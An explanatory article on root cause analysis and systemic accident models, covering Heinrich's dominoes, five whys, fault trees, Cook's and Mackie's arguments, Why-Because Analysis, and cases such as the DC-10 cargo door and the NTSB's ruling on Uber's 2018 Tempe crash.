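# Root causes and systemic accident models: how accidents are explained, from single causes to interacting systems

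## What is a root cause, and where did the search for one come from?

A root cause is the underlying fault or condition whose removal, in the investigator's judgement, would have prevented an accident. Root cause analysis (RCA) is the family of methods that engineers, safety managers and official investigators use to look for one. Manufacturers use it to find out why products are defective, and aviation, rail, nuclear and military bodies use it after crashes and other serious events. From the 1980s on, some safety researchers argued that searching for a root cause is misleading in complex systems, because accidents there result from many interacting conditions. Software engineers and people who study AI failures have since joined the debate.

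### The basic terms

An accident is an unplanned event that causes harm or loss. "Incident" is a wider term that also includes near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. If a cyclist's brake fails and she coasts to a halt unhurt, that is an incident but not an accident. *Learning how to learn from accidents* (2015), a guide from Britain's Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), treats accidents and incidents together, partly because near misses are far more common than injuries and people talk about them more freely.

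A contributing factor is a condition or event that helped cause an accident, though not necessarily the main one. Rain on the road would be a contributing factor in the cyclist's accident. A latent condition is a weakness that goes unnoticed in a system until other events make it matter, such as a brake cable that frays inside its casing for months and then snaps at the first hard stop.

Safety researchers also distinguish the sharp end, the people who operate a system directly, from the blunt end, the people who shape that work through design, budgets, management and regulation. For example, a nurse who gives an injection is at the sharp end, while the hospital manager who decided how many nurses would work that night is at the blunt end.

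To apply the counterfactual test, an investigator asks whether the accident would still have happened without a given factor. If the toast would not have burned had the timer worked, the broken timer was a necessary cause of the burning. In *Root Cause Analysis*, Ladkin (2012) traces the test to the philosopher David Lewis, who took it from David Hume. Under Ladkin's rule for using the test, the investigator imagines a world as close as possible to the real one, but without the factor.

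Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more foreseeable than it was, after learning what happened. When rain ruins a picnic, the guests remember the morning's grey clouds as an obvious warning, even though similar clouds had passed without rain on a dozen other days.

An accident model is a set of assumptions, stated or not, about how accidents happen. Everyone has one. After a crash at a junction, a neighbour who thinks careless drivers cause crashes will ask whether the driver was drunk, while one who blames bad roads will check whether a hedge hides the stop sign.

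### Heinrich's dominoes

The model behind the phrase "root cause" is a chain of events. Its best-known author is Herbert William Heinrich, an assistant superintendent at the Travelers Insurance Company, who published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Heinrich reviewed 75,000 injury and illness cases for the book, 12,000 from insurance records and 63,000 from plant managers. His first axiom was that an injury "invariably results from a completed sequence of factors". The five factors, in order, were ancestry and social environment; a fault of the person, such as recklessness; an unsafe act together with a mechanical or physical hazard; the accident; and the injury.

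Heinrich compared the sequence to a row of dominoes, in which the fall of the first brings down the rest. Textbooks commonly date this model to 1931, as does *Linear and Latent Failure Models*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*. *Drawings, Posters and Metaphors in Safety Science* (Swuste, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) places the domino picture itself in the second edition, of 1941. A root cause fits this picture as the first domino in the row. Heinrich, however, advised preventing the accident by removing the third domino, in the middle of the row, which stood for the unsafe act or the hazard, because an engineer can do little about a worker's ancestry.

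Heinrich's domino metaphor is wrong if taken literally. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is a sufficient cause of the fall of the last, because nothing more has to happen. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, points out that none of Heinrich's five factors is sufficient in this way. People with personal faults need not act unsafely, unsafe acts need not end in accidents, and plenty of accidents injure nobody. Heinrich conceded all of this within a couple of pages and then made almost no further use of the metaphor. Prevention requires only the weaker notion of a necessary cause, something without which the accident would not have happened. An accident can have any number of necessary causes, and removing any one of them would have prevented it, which makes it awkward to call one of them *the* root cause.

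The more lasting problem was that Heinrich attributed 88 per cent of all accidents to the unsafe acts of people, a figure recorded in the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011), the International Labour Organization's reference work on occupational health and safety. More than four in five of his cases came from plant managers, who had some reason to blame the worker. Later writers have questioned both his data and his conclusions.

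Others at the time traced accidents to management. Crystal Eastman's 1910 study included a "death calendar" that recorded 526 work-related deaths in one year in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and she pointed to managers who sent untrained workers, many of them children, to dangerous machines. In 1926 Lewis DeBlois described an accident as a process with management decisions at its centre. Swuste and colleagues, who recount both, suggest that Heinrich's explanation prevailed because it was simple and he promoted it well. The organisational explanation of accidents is therefore older than Heinrich's domino model, and researchers in the 1980s were partly reviving it.

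### The five whys

The simplest way to trace a chain of causes backwards is to keep asking "why?", by convention about five times. Suppose a bakery's cold room warms up one evening and the stock has to be thrown away. Two analysts, Priya and Tom, investigate separately.

| | Priya's answer | Tom's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the cold room warm up? | The compressor stopped. | The compressor stopped. |
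| Why did it stop? | The motor overheated. | The motor overheated. |
| Why did the motor overheat? | Dust had clogged the air filter. | It had run for days almost without a pause. |
| Why was that? | Nobody had cleaned the filter since spring. | The door stood open most of the day, so warm air came in. |
| Why was that? | The technician who used to clean it had left, and nobody took over the job. | The bakers carry trays through every few minutes and prop the door open. |
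| Root cause | A maintenance task without an owner | A door that does not suit the work |
| Action | Put the filter on the weekly rota, with a name beside it | Fit a door that swings open at a push and closes itself |

Priya and Tom agree on the facts until the third question, where they give different answers that are both true. Suppose also that the motor would have coped with either a dirty filter or an open door, but not both. Then each of the two root causes passes the counterfactual test, and each recommendation would have saved the stock. Priya looked at the filter and Tom looked at the door because of their experience, not because the technique required it.

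RoSPA makes the same point with a worker who slips on a factory floor. If the interviewee is thinking about the surroundings, five whys lead from a wet floor to a production line without an enclosure. If they are thinking about the organisation, the whys lead from hurry to a late delivery to fog on the motorway. If they are thinking about the person, the whys lead from the wrong shoes to a partner who has recently walked out. The guide counts all three chains as useful, but a factory can enclose a production line and can do nothing about fog. Hopkins argues more generally that any injury has infinitely many necessary causes (for example, the worker came to work that day), so it makes sense to focus on those that somebody can control.

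That advice is sound, though it brings in a consideration that isn't about causes. Ladkin explicitly allows for such a consideration in his formal definition of a root cause: a necessary causal factor with no further cause behind it *under the stopping rule*, the rule by which an investigator decides when to stop looking for causes.

### Fault trees

A fault tree branches, unlike the five whys, which follow a single line. An engineer writes the unwanted event at the top, lists what could directly cause it, and does the same for each cause, down to basic failures such as a broken switch. Logic gates connect the levels. An OR gate means that any one of the lower events is enough to cause the event above it, while an AND gate means that all of them have to occur together.

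Suppose the bakery now fits a temperature alarm. Its stock spoils overnight only if the room warms up AND the alarm fails to bring anyone. The room warms up if the compressor stops OR somebody leaves the door open. If the compressor stops on one night in 1,000 and the door stays open on one night in 500, the room warms up on about three nights in 1,000, because small probabilities roughly add at an OR gate. If the alarm fails one time in ten, the stock spoils on about three nights in 10,000, or once in nine years, because probabilities multiply at an AND gate. Multiplying is valid only if the failures are independent. If a power cut can both stop the compressor and silence the alarm, the stock will spoil more often than this estimate, perhaps much more often.

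Engineers draw fault trees mainly at the design stage, to find dangerous combinations of failures. The standard reference is the *Fault Tree Handbook* of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A finished tree also lists possible causes for investigators to check after an accident. Ladkin, relying on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, reports that investigators widely used fault trees after the Deepwater Horizon drilling-rig accident.

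### The case for looking for root causes

Root cause analysis works best in factories. Ladkin describes a production line on which only 80 per cent of the items pass inspection, but the owner wants 99.9 per cent. Because the same defect keeps recurring, an engineer can guess its cause, change one thing and count the next day's rejects to check the guess. A broken part allows similar certainty, because someone can remove it, examine it and fit a new one. Major accidents rarely allow such certainty, because they happen once and nobody can rerun the day without the suspected cause.

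The method also leads to specific actions. RoSPA wants each recommendation to cover a single issue and to state what has to happen, who is responsible and by what date. "Put the filter on the rota" meets that standard. A manager who has to act soon and within a budget will reasonably prefer it to "The accident arose from a complex interplay of factors", which may be true but gives them nothing specific to do.

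The search for root causes can also be a corrective to blame. RoSPA complains that some investigators stop at the errors of individuals and never reach what it calls root causes, such as weaknesses in safety management. It cites 1980s research by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's national workplace regulator, which attributed about 75 per cent of the accidents studied to management's failure to take reasonably practicable precautions, and under a quarter to employees' failure to follow procedures. The contrast with Heinrich's 88 per cent suggests that the answer depends a good deal on who is asking and what they count as a cause.

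Careful versions of the method allow for more than one root cause. In ABSG Consulting's *Root Cause Map Guidance Document* (2016), a commercial manual, the analyst first identifies the causal factors of an incident and then looks for the root causes behind each one. Ladkin's technique, Why-Because Analysis, produces a graph in which every arrow must pass the counterfactual test. A second test, the causal completeness test, guards against missing factors. It requires that, if an event had not happened, at least one of its listed causes would not have happened either. Why-Because graphs of commercial aviation accidents typically have between 30 and 120 boxes.

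Qureshi and Campbell (2009), in *Systemic Safety and Accident Modelling of Complex Socio-technical Systems*, write that traditional techniques, including fault trees, treat an accident as arising from a single root cause. That description fits Heinrich's dominoes or a hasty five whys, but not a fault tree with an AND gate, and even less a graph with 120 boxes. Similarly, Busch (2019), in *Heinrich's Local Rationality*, a master's thesis at Lund University, found that recent critics often attribute claims to Heinrich that his work does not support. The criticism applies better to how practitioners use the method under time pressure. The method's defenders agree with its critics on this point. RoSPA, for example, observes that investigators tend to stop looking for evidence once they think they have found "the cause".

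### From single causes to systems

Even the careful methods resemble the domino row in that their arrows run one way, from causes to the accident, and a Why-Because graph has no loops. From the 1980s on, researchers proposed models that depart from this pattern to different degrees. James Reason, a British psychologist, explained accidents by weaknesses in several layers of defence that happen to line up. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that the structure of some technologies makes them prone to accidents, because their parts interact in complex ways with little slack. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, traced accidents through decisions at every level from government down to the equipment. Leveson, who works at MIT, treats safety as a matter of control. In her model, an accident can happen even when every component works, if nothing keeps their joint behaviour within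 safe limits. Erik Hollnagel, whose background is in the study of how people and machines work together, starts with the small adjustments people make to get ordinary work done, which sometimes combine into an accident.

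## Is a root cause found or chosen?

Priya and Tom, the two analysts of the bakery's cold room, both gave true answers but named different root causes. Many safety researchers think the same is true of professional investigators. They see a root cause as a social construction, which an investigator chooses from many candidates under the influence of training, employer and budget. Wrigstad, Bergström and Gustafson (2017), in *One event, three investigations*, start from the premise that causes are not simply there to be discovered.

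That premise could mean that an accident has many real causes and somebody decides which of them to call the root. It could also mean, more radically, that the causes themselves exist only in the investigator's account. The first claim can be true even if the second is false, but writers on safety often shift from one to the other.

### When investigators stop asking

Causes have causes of their own, so anyone who works backwards from an accident has to stop somewhere. In a 1990 paper on human error and causality, Rasmussen described three stop rules that people follow, mostly without noticing. They stop when the information runs out, when they reach an event that is unusual but familiar enough to pass as an explanation, or when they reach something they know how to fix. The third rule partly explains why Tom's five whys ended at the cold-room door, since he could order a better one.

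Investigators differ in which causes are familiar to them and which they can cure, so an operator, a designer and a judge may each stop at a different point in the same chain. Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, call the choice of stop rule arbitrary. They conclude that the causes an investigation emphasises depend largely on assumptions about how accidents happen, which come from the investigators' own understanding and the method they use. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for the rule of stopping at a curable cause, because that rule suits anyone who wants to prevent the next accident, though it would suit a historian poorly.

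Rasmussen also explained why frontline workers are so often identified as the cause. An engineer can trace a burst pipe to corrosion, and the corrosion to a missing coating. When the chain reaches a person who opened the wrong valve, it is much harder to trace what made that action seem sensible at the time, and many investigators don't try.

Tracing an accident's causes one step further can reverse the judgment about whether someone was at fault. In 1994, American fighter jets shot down US Army helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. The official chain of events included the helicopter pilots' failure to switch to the radio frequency required in the zone, but not the reason for it. The American commander of the operation had exempted helicopters from the rule to deal with a different safety problem. An explanation that stops at the radio frequency therefore makes it look as if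 the pilots broke a rule, when they were following an order.

### The DC-10 cargo door

Leveson's best-known illustration of the problem is a cargo door that came open on an American Airlines DC-10 above Windsor, Ontario, in June 1972. Air rushed out of the hold while the cabin above it was still at full pressure, and the difference broke part of the passenger floor, which had control cables running through it. The captain, Bryce McCormick, had worried about this kind of damage and had taught himself to fly the aircraft with the engines alone, and he landed it safely.

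An investigator could call any of these the cause:

- The baggage handler forced the door shut without latching it properly.
- The door could look closed from the outside, with its handle in the right position, when it was not.
- The cockpit warning system could fail, so that the crew took off without knowing.
- The floor could not withstand a sudden loss of pressure beneath it.
- The designers had run the control cables through the floor.

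Each of them passes the counterfactual test. The flight would have been uneventful, or at least much less dangerous, with a properly latched door, a door that could not look shut when it was open, a reliable warning, a stronger floor or cables routed elsewhere.

McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, chose the baggage handler as the cause and looked for a way to stop handlers from forcing the door. Investigators at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had recommended changes to the aircraft's design, as had the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American accidents, and engineers at the subcontractor that designed the fuselage. In March 1974 the cargo door of a fully loaded Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris. The floor collapsed, the control cables broke and 346 people died. The company blamed the ground crew again, but this time the FAA ordered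 modifications to every DC-10. From July 1975 it also required all wide-bodied jets to be able to tolerate a hole of twenty square feet in the fuselage.

Leveson concludes that labelling the handler's error as the root cause left the design flaws in place for the second accident. The example supports her, but it also counts against the idea that one choice of cause is as good as another. Thousands of handlers close cargo doors every day, in the dark and in the rain, and some of them will make mistakes. A door that cannot look shut when it is open protects against all of those mistakes. The engineers who recommended design changes had chosen a better cause to act on than the company had, and they did so before the Paris crash confirmed it.

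Investigators also have to choose how to explain the step from one event to the next. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 was approaching Cali, in Colombia. The crew asked for clearance to fly the approach that starts from a radio beacon called Rozo. A pilot then typed R into the flight management computer, but in its database R stood for Romeo, a different beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Nobody disputes the request or the keystroke, but Leveson lists seven ways to explain how one led to the other. The pilot did not check the effect of the entry. The captain skipped the normal verification by the other pilot. The printed approach chart identified Rozo as R, although the computer did not. The computer did not show that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest. The airline had not warned its crews about duplicate identifiers. The company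 that supplied both the charts and the database had not told airlines how they differed. No worldwide standard governed such databases. All seven explanations can be true together, so reporting only one of them reflects the investigator's choice.

### What you look for is what you find

Hollnagel turned this observation into the principle that what you look for is what you find. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), which he wrote with Jonas Lundberg and Carl Rollenhagen, compares eight accident investigation manuals on three points: each manual's assumptions about how factors combine to cause or prevent an accident, the kinds of factor it covers, and the activities that make up an investigation.

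The researchers classed the models in all eight manuals as complex linear. In Hollnagel's classification, a simple linear model is a single chain, like Heinrich's dominoes. A complex linear model adds hidden weaknesses and failed defences, but the effects still travel in one direction, towards the accident. Hollnagel contrasts both with models in which an accident emerges from the interaction of ordinary activities. The manuals generally instructed investigators to consider people, technology, organisation and information, but the researchers found that the causes identified still reflected the model. An investigator instructed to look for failed defences, for example, will report failed defences. The researchers added a second principle, "what you find is what you fix", because the causes in a report typically became a list of specific problems to repair.

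Comparing manuals shows what employers tell investigators to look for, but not what the same investigators would have found with a different manual. Learning that takes an experiment, or at least several analyses of one accident. It also matters how aware investigators are of their assumptions. According to an article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), accident models supply the rationale for methods of analysis, but people rarely recognise these models explicitly.

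Investigators in the same country can start from different beliefs about what causes accidents. For *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* (2010), Rollenhagen and three co-authors surveyed 108 investigators in Swedish healthcare, transport, nuclear power and rescue services. The investigators differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as a dominant cause of accidents. They also thought they had rather few people to do the work.

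The same team looked more closely at these pressures by interviewing 22 Swedish investigators from healthcare, road, rail, shipping, nuclear power and the national workplace regulator. Their first analysis found that many inquiries followed Rasmussen's rule about cures, ending at what the researchers called "preventable causes", the level at which somebody could see a practical remedy. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues (2012), in *Olycksutredning och sedan?* (roughly, "Accident investigation, and then what?"), returned to the interviews and added three with air traffic control investigators.

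The investigators in these interviews began with broad questions: what chance people had had to act correctly in the situation, and how that situation had come about, for example through decisions higher up. In practice the inquiry often narrowed. Lundberg and colleagues report that the choice of remedies depended only partly on which causes the analysis found most important, and also on how easy it was to think of a concrete proposal. Investigators then had to persuade the people who would pay for the changes, and met four main kinds of resistance: the cost, an unwillingness to follow rules, a demand for stronger justification, and a feeling that safety was not very important. The resulting changes can therefore be lopsided even if the inquiry was balanced. The researchers remark that the factors behind accidents can also affect investigations.

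This evidence qualifies the follow-on claim that investigators fix what they find. An investigator may know that chronic understaffing mattered most but recommend a checklist because it has a chance of being accepted. The investigator is then choosing a remedy without changing their view of the causes. Twenty-five interviews can show that such pressures exist in seven sectors, but not how often they change the content of a report.

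### Three inquiries into one death

If investigators find what they look for, organisations with different jobs should find different causes in the same accident. Wrigstad and colleagues had a rare chance to check this with a case from a Swedish university hospital. In October 2010 a patient there had a heart valve replaced and was recovering in the thoracic intensive care unit with a temporary pacemaker. On the fourth evening the unit was running short of beds, so the doctors on call moved her to the cardiology unit as a "satellite patient", which meant that cardiology staff cared for her while the thoracic unit kept medical responsibility. During the night a nurse on a routine check found her lifeless, and the staff could not revive her.

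The hospital investigated the death in four months and wrote 14 pages. The National Board of Health and Welfare, the regulator at the time, took 24 months and wrote 18. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, which more often investigates events such as air and rail accidents, took 33 months and wrote 81. The researchers hypothesized that three bodies with different purposes might construct the causes differently.

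The hospital and the accident authority each named four causal factors, and three were nearly the same: the hurried handover between staff, the lack of a proper routine for satellite patients, and the way staff used the heart-monitoring equipment. The hospital's fourth factor was a shortage of nurses that night, and the authority's was the difficulty of keeping watch over the patient. The regulator, whose task was to review the hospital's inquiry, added no factors. All the factors concerned the six hours or so between the patient's transfer and her death. Nobody looked for a cause in the wider health system outside the hospital.

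The three teams listed the same causes, but this is weak evidence that the causes were there to be found, because the teams were not independent. In the Swedish system, the hospital's own report is always a main source for the authorities' inquiries. Wrigstad and colleagues mention this simpler explanation for the agreement but prefer another, that all three teams shared a picture of accidents as departures from a safe norm. The study therefore counts against the expectation that different institutions will automatically find different causes, but it leaves open whether three independent teams would have agreed.

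The accident authority recorded several telling facts without counting them as causes. Between 2006 and 2012, staff had filed 17 incident reports about heart monitoring in that one cardiology unit. The full Swedish manual for the equipment ran to 366 pages. The manufacturer found no fault in the machines, and the inquiries then turned to the conduct of the staff. Wrigstad and colleagues would have asked why the equipment had to change when a patient moved down the corridor, and why bed shortages were so common that the hospital had an informal routine for them. Their own method is open to the same objection, because they went through the reports looking for neglected systemic factors and found some.

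### Cook's argument against the root cause

The most quoted case against root causes takes up less than a page. Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, sets out eighteen short points about hospitals, power stations, transport and similar systems. Richard Cook was a physician at the University of Chicago, and his treatise later found many readers among software engineers, John Allspaw for one. The argument about causes runs through several of the points:

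1. Dangerous systems have many layers of defence, including backup equipment, training, procedures and regulation. These stop most failures before they do any harm.
2. One failure is therefore not enough for a catastrophe. Several small ones have to join up. Each is necessary, and only the combination is sufficient.
3. A complex system always contains a changing collection of such flaws. People regard them as minor, because on its own each of them is.
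4. So no single flaw is *the* cause of an accident, and naming one "root cause" is a mistake.
5. Remedies aimed at the last link in the chain do little good, because the same combination of flaws was unlikely to occur again anyway. They may even do harm by making the system more complicated.

Cook adds that people name a root cause to meet a social and cultural need to blame something specific. In a footnote, he supports this with anthropological work on how the Huli, a people of Papua New Guinea, think about accidents and liability.

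The first three steps are plausible for well-defended systems, the kind Cook has in mind, though a cyclist with only one brake can still crash because of a single fault. The fourth step depends on what "root cause" means. If it means a fault that was enough to cause the accident by itself, the argument succeeds, and accidents in well-defended systems have no root cause. But in the usual sense of the term, each of Cook's necessary flaws is a root cause, so his argument shows only that there is more than one.

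The fact that several causes are jointly necessary does not establish the claim about blame either, because it is a point of logic and does not explain why a person singles out one of them. Some people do so to blame a scapegoat, and others because they have a budget for one repair. Anthropologists can show that different societies attribute accidents differently. This is good evidence about attribution, but different evidence would be needed to show that the physical causes also vary between societies, for example that a weak floor holds in one and breaks in another.

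The fifth step depends on how accidents repeat. Cook is right that an identical combination of flaws will rarely recur, but a single flaw may recur many times in different combinations.

### How people pick one cause out of many

Philosophers knew about this problem long before safety researchers did. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill considered a man who eats a certain dish and dies. People say the dish killed him, although it would not have done so without his constitution and health being as they were. Mill argued that the real cause is the whole set of conditions. He called the way people pick one condition as "the cause" capricious, and saw no scientific basis for it. Cook's fourth step reaches a similar conclusion some 150 years later.

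J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher, gave the idea a more exact form in 1965. Suppose experts say that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not sufficient, because the fire also needed something flammable nearby and the absence of a working sprinkler. Nor was it necessary for there to be a fire at all, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition: an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition which is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. In symbols, let S be the short circuit, O the overturned stove, M the flammable material and N the missing sprinkler. Then, in this simplified house,

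fire occurs if and only if (S and M and N) or (O and M and N).

The short circuit is a necessary part of the first bracket, and the first bracket is one of two ways to get a fire.

Under Mackie's definition, which slightly corrects Cook's wording, a flaw is necessary only within the particular combination that occurred. The formula can also be used to compare possible fixes, though Mackie did not need it for that. S and N were equally necessary on the night of the fire, but N is the better one to fix, because repairing the wiring removes S and prevents one kind of fire, while a sprinkler removes N and prevents both.

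The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that people choose causes less capriciously than Mill supposed. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), they observed that people pick out either something abnormal in the circumstances or a deliberate human act. People don't say that oxygen caused a house fire, because houses always contain oxygen. But if a factory keeps oxygen out of a delicate process and some leaks in, the leak would be the obvious cause of a fire. What counts as normal also depends on who is asking. When a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips, his wife blames the parsnips because she knows he usually eats without trouble, while his doctor, who is comparing him with healthy people, blames the ulcer. Both answers are reasonable because they rest on different comparisons.

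The preference for abnormal causes is a problem for safety work. An inquiry that looks for what was unusual about the day will miss conditions that hold every day, and those are the most likely to contribute to the next accident. In the Swedish hospital, the missed handover looked like a cause because it departed from the norm, while the bed shortages and satellite patients seemed like background because they were routine. The law has a further reason to stop at a deliberate act, since a court needs to establish who is responsible, but a designer who wants a safer door does not.

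### Three causes of one injury

An invented case illustrates the difference between being a cause and being worth fixing. A reversing forklift truck in a parcel depot hits a worker and breaks his leg. Amina, the depot's manager, establishes three conditions: tall shelving hid the corner from the driver, the truck's reversing alarm was silent, and the worker was walking through the loading lane, the short way to the canteen. She is satisfied that all three were necessary, because the driver would have braked if he had had a clear view, the worker would have stepped aside if the alarm had sounded, and the worker would not have been there if he had taken the longer route.

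Amina then goes through all 40 injuries and near misses of the past five years, including this one. For each, she asks whether it would still have happened without the silent alarm, without the short cut and without the shelving.

| Condition | Cost of removing it | Incidents that needed it | Cost per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent reversing alarm | £200 for repairs | 6 | about £33 |
| Short cut through the loading lane | £3,000 for a fence and a gate | 18 | about £167 |
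| Shelving at the corner | £60,000 to rearrange the depot | 4 | £15,000 |

The counterfactual test cannot rank the three conditions for the broken leg, because all three pass it, but we can rank them by looking at the other incidents. Repairing the alarm would have prevented the most incidents for the money, and removing the short cut would have prevented the most harm. Three of the 40 incidents depended on both the silent alarm and the short cut, so the two repairs together would have prevented 6 + 18 − 3 = 21. Suppose that three of the four incidents that depended on the shelving are already among those 21. Moving the shelves would then cost £60,000 and prevent one more.

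An investigator looking for something abnormal would have named the silent alarm as the cause, because a reversing alarm ought to sound. The same investigator would have overlooked the short cut, because everybody used it. As Cook would predict, the exact combination of circumstances that broke the man's leg may never occur again, but people will keep walking through the loading lane.

Amina's ranking depends on her purpose. A court deciding on compensation would want to know who ignored the broken alarm, and might care little about the fence. But given her purpose, the ranking is not a matter of taste. Someone who insisted on the shelving would waste most of £60,000, whatever their training or accident model.

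In the figures, a near miss counts as much as a broken leg. Workers may also report some kinds of incident more readily than others, and the figures leave out the side effects of each repair. If the fence makes people walk past the lorry bay, Amina may have replaced one danger with a worse one. Cook warns that remedies can have this effect, which is a reason to watch what happens after the fence goes up.

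### The reply from Why-Because Analysis

Ladkin's Why-Because Analysis separates what an analyst finds from what an analyst chooses. Whether an arrow in one of its graphs passes the counterfactual test depends on the aircraft, the weather and the people involved, not on who drew it. The analyst still chooses which boxes to emphasize, which to act on, and where to stop drawing.

A small part of a graph for the DC-10 accidents could start with the broken control cables. The analyst asks what was necessary for the cables to break, and finds that the floor had to give way and the cables had to run through it. The floor gave way because the hold had lost its pressure, the cabin above still had pressure, and the floor was not strong enough for the difference. The hold lost pressure because the door came open in flight, and the door came open because it was not properly latched. The aircraft took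 off in that state because the door looked shut from outside and no warning reached the crew.

At each step the analyst applies the two tests. The counterfactual test identifies arrows that don't belong. If the cables would have broken even with the floor intact, the analyst removes the arrow from the floor to the cables. The causal completeness test identifies missing causes. Suppose that, to explain the floor's collapse, the analyst had written only that the hold lost pressure and the cabin did not. A much stronger floor would have held under those conditions, so the analyst adds the strength of the floor.

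The graph includes both the baggage handler, as a cause of the badly latched door, and the door's deceptive design. McDonnell Douglas and its critics could both accept that a handler had forced the door and that it could look shut when it wasn't. They disagreed about which cause to change. Leveson's seven explanations of the mistake at Cali are not rivals either, because an analyst can test each one and include all those that pass in the graph.

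This is a good answer to the radical claim that the causes exist only in the investigator's account. It does not refute the modest version, and Ladkin accepts this by making the stopping rule part of his definition of a root cause. The graph also involves choices beyond what to emphasize, for three reasons.

Absences are the most troublesome causes. If a supervisor had checked the cargo door before departure, the DC-10 would have been safe, so the lack of a supervisor's check passes the counterfactual test. So does the lack of a second supervisor, a camera or a passing engineer who could have checked the door. No causal graph can include every missing safeguard. The analyst includes the ones that somebody should have provided, which requires a norm that the counterfactual test doesn't supply.

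Some counterfactuals are also much clearer than others. An engineer can calculate or measure whether a stronger floor would have held. Whether the accident would have happened "if the company had taken safety more seriously" depends on what one imagines the company doing differently. The further an analyst moves from the hardware towards management and regulation, the more room reasonable people have to disagree about what caused what. Whether trained analysts actually agree can be tested, and researchers have compared methods to find out.

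Finally, the test gives a strange result when either of two faults would be enough on its own. Suppose Amina's forklift alarm had both a flat battery and a cut wire. Repairing only one would not have made the alarm sound, so according to the test, neither fault caused the silence. An analyst can avoid this result by treating the two faults as one condition, "the alarm had no working power supply", but has to notice the problem first.

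Most readers will not study a complete causal graph. Ministers, journalists and families want to know in a sentence or two why an aircraft crashed, and in many countries an official body has to write that short explanation.

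## Why do official reports name a probable cause?

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the official body that investigates transport accidents in the United States, calls its short explanation of an accident the probable cause. The term is unrelated to the "probable cause" that American police need for an arrest. Under *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, the NTSB must establish the "facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause" of civil aviation accidents and many road, rail, pipeline and water accidents. Congress had already used the phrase in the Federal Aviation Act of 1958.

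### How the board decides

NTSB staff investigate the accident and draft findings, a probable cause and recommendations. The board's members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, debate the draft in a public meeting and can change it before they vote on it. For the 2025 midair collision near Washington, staff proposed 48 recommendations, according to the television station KTVZ, and the members approved 50. A member can attach a personal statement to the report.

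An agency may publish the facts of an accident separately from the cause. The NTSB released more than 400 pages of documents about a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, two weeks before its members met to decide the cause (Fortune, 2019).

Other federal agencies may take part in an investigation, but the law bars them from helping to decide the probable cause. This matters most for the FAA, whose own conduct is often in question because it runs air traffic control. The NTSB does not assign blame, and courts may not admit any part of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

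The board usually lists contributing factors beneath the probable cause. The section of the law that imposes the duty does not mention contributing factors or require a ranking of causes, so the ranking is the board's own practice.

Some countries, including Australia and Canada, do not name a probable cause in their accident reports. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the rules for aviation investigations in Annex 13 to the Convention on Civil Aviation. Annex 13 allows a country to report causes, contributing factors or both. It defines a contributing factor as something whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, which is easier to satisfy than the counterfactual test. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau lists contributing factors, then other factors that increased risk. Canada's Transportation Safety Board puts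 causes and contributing factors under one heading and lists findings about risk separately. Reports in both countries can therefore list a pilot's mistake alongside an airline's poor training, although readers may still give most weight to whichever comes first.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system was driving itself through Tempe at 45 miles an hour. An Uber operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

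- About 6 seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.
- At 5.6 seconds, with the car roughly 100 metres away, the system detected Herzberg. It classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it did not predict her path correctly.
- At 1.2 seconds, the system determined that a collision was imminent and that it could not brake hard enough to avoid one. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency merely to soften an impact, and relied on the operator instead.
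- About 1 second before impact, the operator looked up.
- At 0.02 seconds, she began to steer. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

Uber had removed or underused several safeguards. It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever the experimental system was running, because it worried that the two radars would interfere with each other. At first it put two people in each car, but it later removed the second. It also had cameras pointing at its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

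The NTSB's members voted unanimously on the probable cause, as Laing reported for *The Detroit News*, which was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The board then listed contributing factors, starting with Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. It attributed all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The last factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

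Eleven of the board's 19 detailed findings, however, concern Uber's driving system or how the company managed its tests, and only two concern the operator's inattention. One of those two describes her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. She had made the same trip 73 times without a crash. The board addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations, and in those that dealt with inattentive operators, it asked companies and regulators to plan for them. Visual Expert, a commentator's website on human perception and accidents, called the division into probable cause and contributing factors highly surprising, because the NTSB accepted that people who monitor automation become less vigilant.

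The operator's inattention passes the counterfactual test, because the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But with the same findings, the board could have named Uber's testing of an unfinished system on public roads without adequate safeguards as the probable cause, and the operator's distraction as a contributing factor.

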